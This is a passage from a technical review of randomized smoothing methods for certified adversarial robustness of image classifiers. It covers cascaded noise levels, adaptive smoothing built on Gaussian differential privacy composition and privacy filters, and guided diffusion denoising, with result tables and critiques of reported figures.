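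The two-level cascade has the best result. Compared with a fixed σ of 0.5 and the same fine-tuning, it gains 10 points of plain accuracy and loses almost no certified accuracy at any radius. The three-level cascade is far more accurate than a fixed σ of 1.0, but its certified accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0 is well below that of a fixed σ of 0.5.

The gain in plain accuracy comes from images for which no class gets more than half of the votes at σ = 1.0. With that level alone, 43.8% of images had no majority class, and 7.6% had a confident wrong answer. The three-level cascade reduced the share without a majority class to 5.0% but increased confident errors to 14.5%, because each further stage can add more of them. Fine-tuning with both losses raised confident errors further, to 16.8%. Using only the loss that pushes wrong predictions apart lowered them to 11.4% and gave the highest plain accuracy,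 83.9%, but smaller radii.

The predictions at different noise levels also have to agree with each other. When Jeong and Shin cascaded three networks trained separately for the three noise levels, plain accuracy was 70.7%, although the network for σ = 0.25 reached 87.0% by itself. Using the same denoiser and classifier at every level avoids much of this loss.

On ImageNet, the fine-tuned three-level cascade raised plain accuracy from 30.6% with a fixed σ of 1.0 to 72.5%. The paper also reports that cascading without fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.6%. Cascading cannot have caused this increase, because with 10,000 samples only σ = 1.0 can certify a radius of 2.0, and the first stage of the cascade runs exactly the same test as the fixed-noise method. The two evaluations must have differed in some other way, so a difference of a couple of points between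 them means little.

### The preference for large noise

Sun and colleagues criticize the cascade for always choosing the largest noise level that certifies the input, which is often not the best one. Suppose class A gets 55% of the votes at σ = 1.0, 95% at σ = 0.5 and 99% at σ = 0.25. The radii at these levels are 0.13, 0.82 and 0.58. The cascade stops at σ = 1.0 and reports 0.13.

Raising the threshold p₀ would send this image on to σ = 0.5, but it also shortens every radius. In Jeong and Shin's test on CIFAR-10, raising p₀ from 0.5 to 0.6 increased plain accuracy from 81.1% to 83.9% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%. At p₀ = 0.9, both were lower than at p₀ = 0.5.

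An appendix to the paper gives a more direct answer, called the max-radius policy. It takes votes at all noise levels and returns the class from the level with the largest σΦ⁻¹(p). This is the per-input search for the best radius, restricted to a short list of levels, but with a valid certificate. The certificate is valid because each class's score, defined as its largest σΦ⁻¹(p) over all levels, changes by at most one unit per unit of distance the input moves. The winning class therefore stays ahead within a distance of half the gap between the two highest scores.

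In the example, A's score is 0.82. If B gets all the remaining votes, its best score is Φ⁻¹(0.45) = −0.13, at σ = 1.0. The certified radius is (0.82 + 0.13)/2, about 0.47. This is much larger than the cascade's 0.13 but well below the 0.82 that an unsound per-input search would give. Jeong and Shin write that this policy often certifies more than the cascade when there are enough samples. They preferred the cascade because the policy needs a full vote at every level for every prediction, and comparing the levels requires accurate estimates.

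### Choosing the next step from earlier noisy outputs

The cascade takes complete votes at each noise level. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) instead uses several noise levels within each run of the base classifier. Each run processes two or more copies of the input, each with fresh noise, and what it does with one copy can depend on the earlier ones. The system then takes a majority vote over many complete runs.

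The proof comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much the output of a randomized computation can reveal about its input. It usually protects one person's record in a database, but it can also hide a small change to an image. In *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Smith and Thakurta (2022) call a computation μ-Gaussian differentially private (μ-GDP) if its outputs on two neighbouring inputs are at least as hard to tell apart as samples from two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ. A smaller μ means the output reveals less.

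Three facts are enough for the certificate:

- Adding noise of level σ to two inputs at distance r gives μ = r/σ.
- Processing the noisy result further, without looking at the input again, cannot increase μ.
- Two steps with μ₁ and μ₂ together have μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²), even if the second step depends on the output of the first.

If step i uses noise of level σ_i, then μ_i = r/σ_i, and the whole run has μ = r√(Σ 1/σ_i²). This equals r/σ for a single noise level σ that satisfies

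1/σ² = Σ 1/σ_i².

Let p_A be the share of runs on the original input that return class A. By the definition of μ-GDP, the share for an input at distance r is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). This is the same expression as in the half-space proof, so the certified radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose the total σ is 0.5, which gives a budget of 1/0.5² = 4. A first noisy copy at σ₁ = 1.0 uses 1 and leaves 3 for the second, so σ₂ = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. If p_A is 0.99, the radius is 1.16, the same as for a single copy at σ = 0.5. Adapting the second step to the first copy does not reduce this radius, because averaging the two copies with suitable weights gives a noisy copy at σ = 0.5.

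The procedure is sound because it never uses anything computed from the clean input. The second step depends on the first noisy output, which the system computes anew from x + δ when the attacker submits it. The attack can change how likely each first output is, but the first share of the budget accounts for this. For any given first output, the second step performs the same operation on x as on x + δ. The fixed-noise classifier and the deployed classifier are therefore the same.

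Every run has to count in the vote, including those in which the first look was unclear. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding unclear runs and computing p_A from the rest can produce false certificates, because the share of discarded runs also changes when the input moves. In the paper's one-dimensional example with σ = 1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the retained votes and the standard formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction already changes at distance 0.1. Dividing by the total number of runs, including discarded ones, gives the correct radius of 0.1.

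### Masks against small changes to every pixel

Lyu and colleagues use the two steps to find the important part of an image. In the first step, a small network receives a noisy copy of the image and gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The second step multiplies the image by this mask and adds noise, which can be weaker if the mask removes much of the image. The base classifier then receives a weighted average of the two noisy images. In the experiments, each step gets half of the budget, so σ₁ = σ₂ = √2·σ.

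This helps against attacks measured in ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel separately. An attacker who may change each of d values by r can move the image by a Euclidean distance of up to r√d. If a mask keeps only a quarter of the pixels, the masked image can move by only half that distance, so half the noise gives the same protection. With a total σ of 0.5, the mask reduces the noise in the second look from 0.707 to 0.354. Averaging the two looks then leaves noise of about 0.32 on the pixels the mask keeps, compared with 0.5 for a single look without a mask.

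The mask brings no such benefit against ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker can put the entire change into the pixels the mask keeps. The composition theorem is an ℓ2 result, so Sun and colleagues' statement that the method does not generalize to ℓ2 norms is true only of the masks.

Lyu and colleagues built a test in which masks should help. They placed CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger, irrelevant background pictures. The table gives plain accuracy in per cent at σ = 1.0, averaged over three training runs:

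| Size of the whole picture | Standard smoothing | Best non-adaptive method | Adaptive masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (no background) | 48.0 | 48.0 | 49.3 |
| 48 × 48 | 42.5 | 45.1 | 47.6 |
| 64 × 64 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 50.4 |
| 96 × 96 | 33.8 | 41.3 | 56.3 |

The advantage grows with the background, as the theory predicts. However, the evaluation certified only 200 test images per setting, with a permitted error of 5% instead of the usual 0.1%. The figures are also not entirely consistent. For 64 × 64 pictures at σ = 0.5, the masks score 69.9% in the main table, a lead of 6.9 points, but 65.4% in the appendix, a lead of 1.4 points.

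They also ran the method of Súkeník and colleagues, which lets σ vary slowly. It was less accurate than standard smoothing in every setting. At 96 × 96 with σ = 0.5 or more, its accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of random guessing, despite extensive tuning of the learning rate.

The second task is to detect whether a person's mouth is slightly open in 160 × 160 crops from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. At σ = 0.5, masks raised plain accuracy from 91.0% to 94.3%, and certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 from 45.0% to 79.3%. A fixed mask did not help, because the mouth was in a different place in each crop.

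On unmodified ImageNet pictures, the gains were small. Certified accuracy rose from 48.9% to 50.5% at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.001, and from 21.7% to 23.1% at σ = 1.0 and radius 0.005. Adjacent brightness levels in an 8-bit image differ by 0.0039, so a radius of 0.001 does not cover even the smallest possible change to such an image. The ℓ∞ radii are this small because the formula divides the ℓ2 radius by √d, and masks do not remove that factor.

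Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for standard smoothing.

### Privacy filters

In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, the designer fixes each σ_i in advance, so earlier outputs can affect what a step does but not how much of the budget it uses. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction for privacy results in general, and calls composition fully adaptive when the budgets may also depend on earlier outputs.

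Fully adaptive composition needs a privacy filter. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) describes it as an intermediary that monitors the steps and halts them to keep the total privacy loss within a budget set in advance. For Gaussian privacy, the filter simply keeps Σμ_i² at or below μ₀². Smith and Thakurta proved that if this bound holds in every possible run, the whole interaction is μ₀-GDP. Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022) proved this independently in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

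With a total σ of 0.5, the budget is again 4. After a first look at σ = 1.0, which uses 1, a system could use the remaining 3 on one look at σ = 0.577. If the first output was unclear, the system could instead take a second look at σ = 1.0, which uses 1, and a third at σ = 0.707, which uses 2. Both plans use exactly 4, and the system may choose between them after seeing the first output.

Smith and Thakurta's proof shows why this is allowed. It starts with a single noisy measurement that uses the whole budget. It then generates the answers to all the steps from that measurement, one by one, adding the right amount of extra noise each time without knowing the later steps in advance. The answers have exactly the same distribution as in the real interaction. In smoothing, a run with several unmasked looks is therefore equivalent to an ordinary base classifier that receives one noisy copy at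 level σ. The certificate is no weaker, but the looks together provide no more information about the image than that single copy.

This simple rule is specific to Gaussian privacy. According to *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026), Gaussian privacy is the only case of f-differential privacy for which accurate fully adaptive bounds are available.

### Guided denoising with a filter

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, a workshop paper, apply the filter to a diffusion model. Instead of denoising a noisy copy of the input, their method starts from pure noise and gradually turns it into a picture that resembles the input:

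1. The diffusion model predicts a clean image from the current noisy one.
2. The system moves this prediction most of the way towards the real input x, by a factor of 0.8 or 0.9.
3. It combines the result with the current image and adds fresh noise, at a level that the diffusion model chooses for each pixel.
4. The filter subtracts the cost of this step from each pixel's budget, which starts at 1/σ². Once the budget is used up, the system no longer looks at x.

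The method needs a filter because the amount of budget a step uses depends on the noise level the diffusion model sets, which depends on the picture so far. Each pixel has the same total budget, so an attack of Euclidean size r gives at most μ = r/σ for the whole image, and the ℓ2 radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Shpilevskiy and colleagues tested 250 ImageNet pictures. The comparison methods are one-step denoising, by Carlini and colleagues, and DensePure, which removes the noise in many steps. "Five votes" means that each run finishes the denoising five times and takes the majority class. The figures are certified accuracy in per cent at radius 0:

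| Method | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| Guided, five votes | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| Guided, then one-step denoising | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |

The guided method brings no certified gain at σ = 1.0. At σ = 1.5 and 2.0 it is clearly better than one-step denoising, but it leads DensePure with five votes by only three and two images, respectively. The version that finishes with one-step denoising had the highest plain accuracy when abstentions were ignored, with 70.0%, 60.0% and 48.0% at the three noise levels, compared with 69.6%, 55.2% and 46.8% for one-step denoising alone. With a single vote, the guided method's small lead over one-step denoising at σ = 1.5 and 2.0 shrinks at larger radii.

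The printed algorithm also mistakenly starts the budget at 1/σ instead of the 1/σ² that the proof requires. The two are equal at σ = 1.0, but at 1.5 and 2.0 the printed version would give the system too clear an image, and the certified radii would be 22% and 41% too large. The gains appear at exactly these two levels, though Shpilevskiy and colleagues attribute this to one-step denoising already working well at σ = 1.0 and leaving little to improve. The results stand if the code uses the correct budget, which is worth checking before relying on them.

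### What each procedure can vary

| Procedure | What can depend on the input | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Cascaded smoothing | The noise level that decides the class | The list of levels, their order and the threshold |
| Adaptive Randomized Smoothing | The mask, and with it the noise in the second look | The budget of each step, and so the total |
| Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing | How each pixel's budget is spread over the steps | The total budget of each pixel |

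Only the cascade lets different images have different ceilings on their certified radius, which was the original reason for varying σ. The other two give every image the same total σ and try to raise p_A by using it better. A filter does not change this, because the total must still be fixed in advance. Lyu and colleagues suggest that privacy odometers, which keep a running bound on the budget used so far, might one day allow the total to depend on the input.
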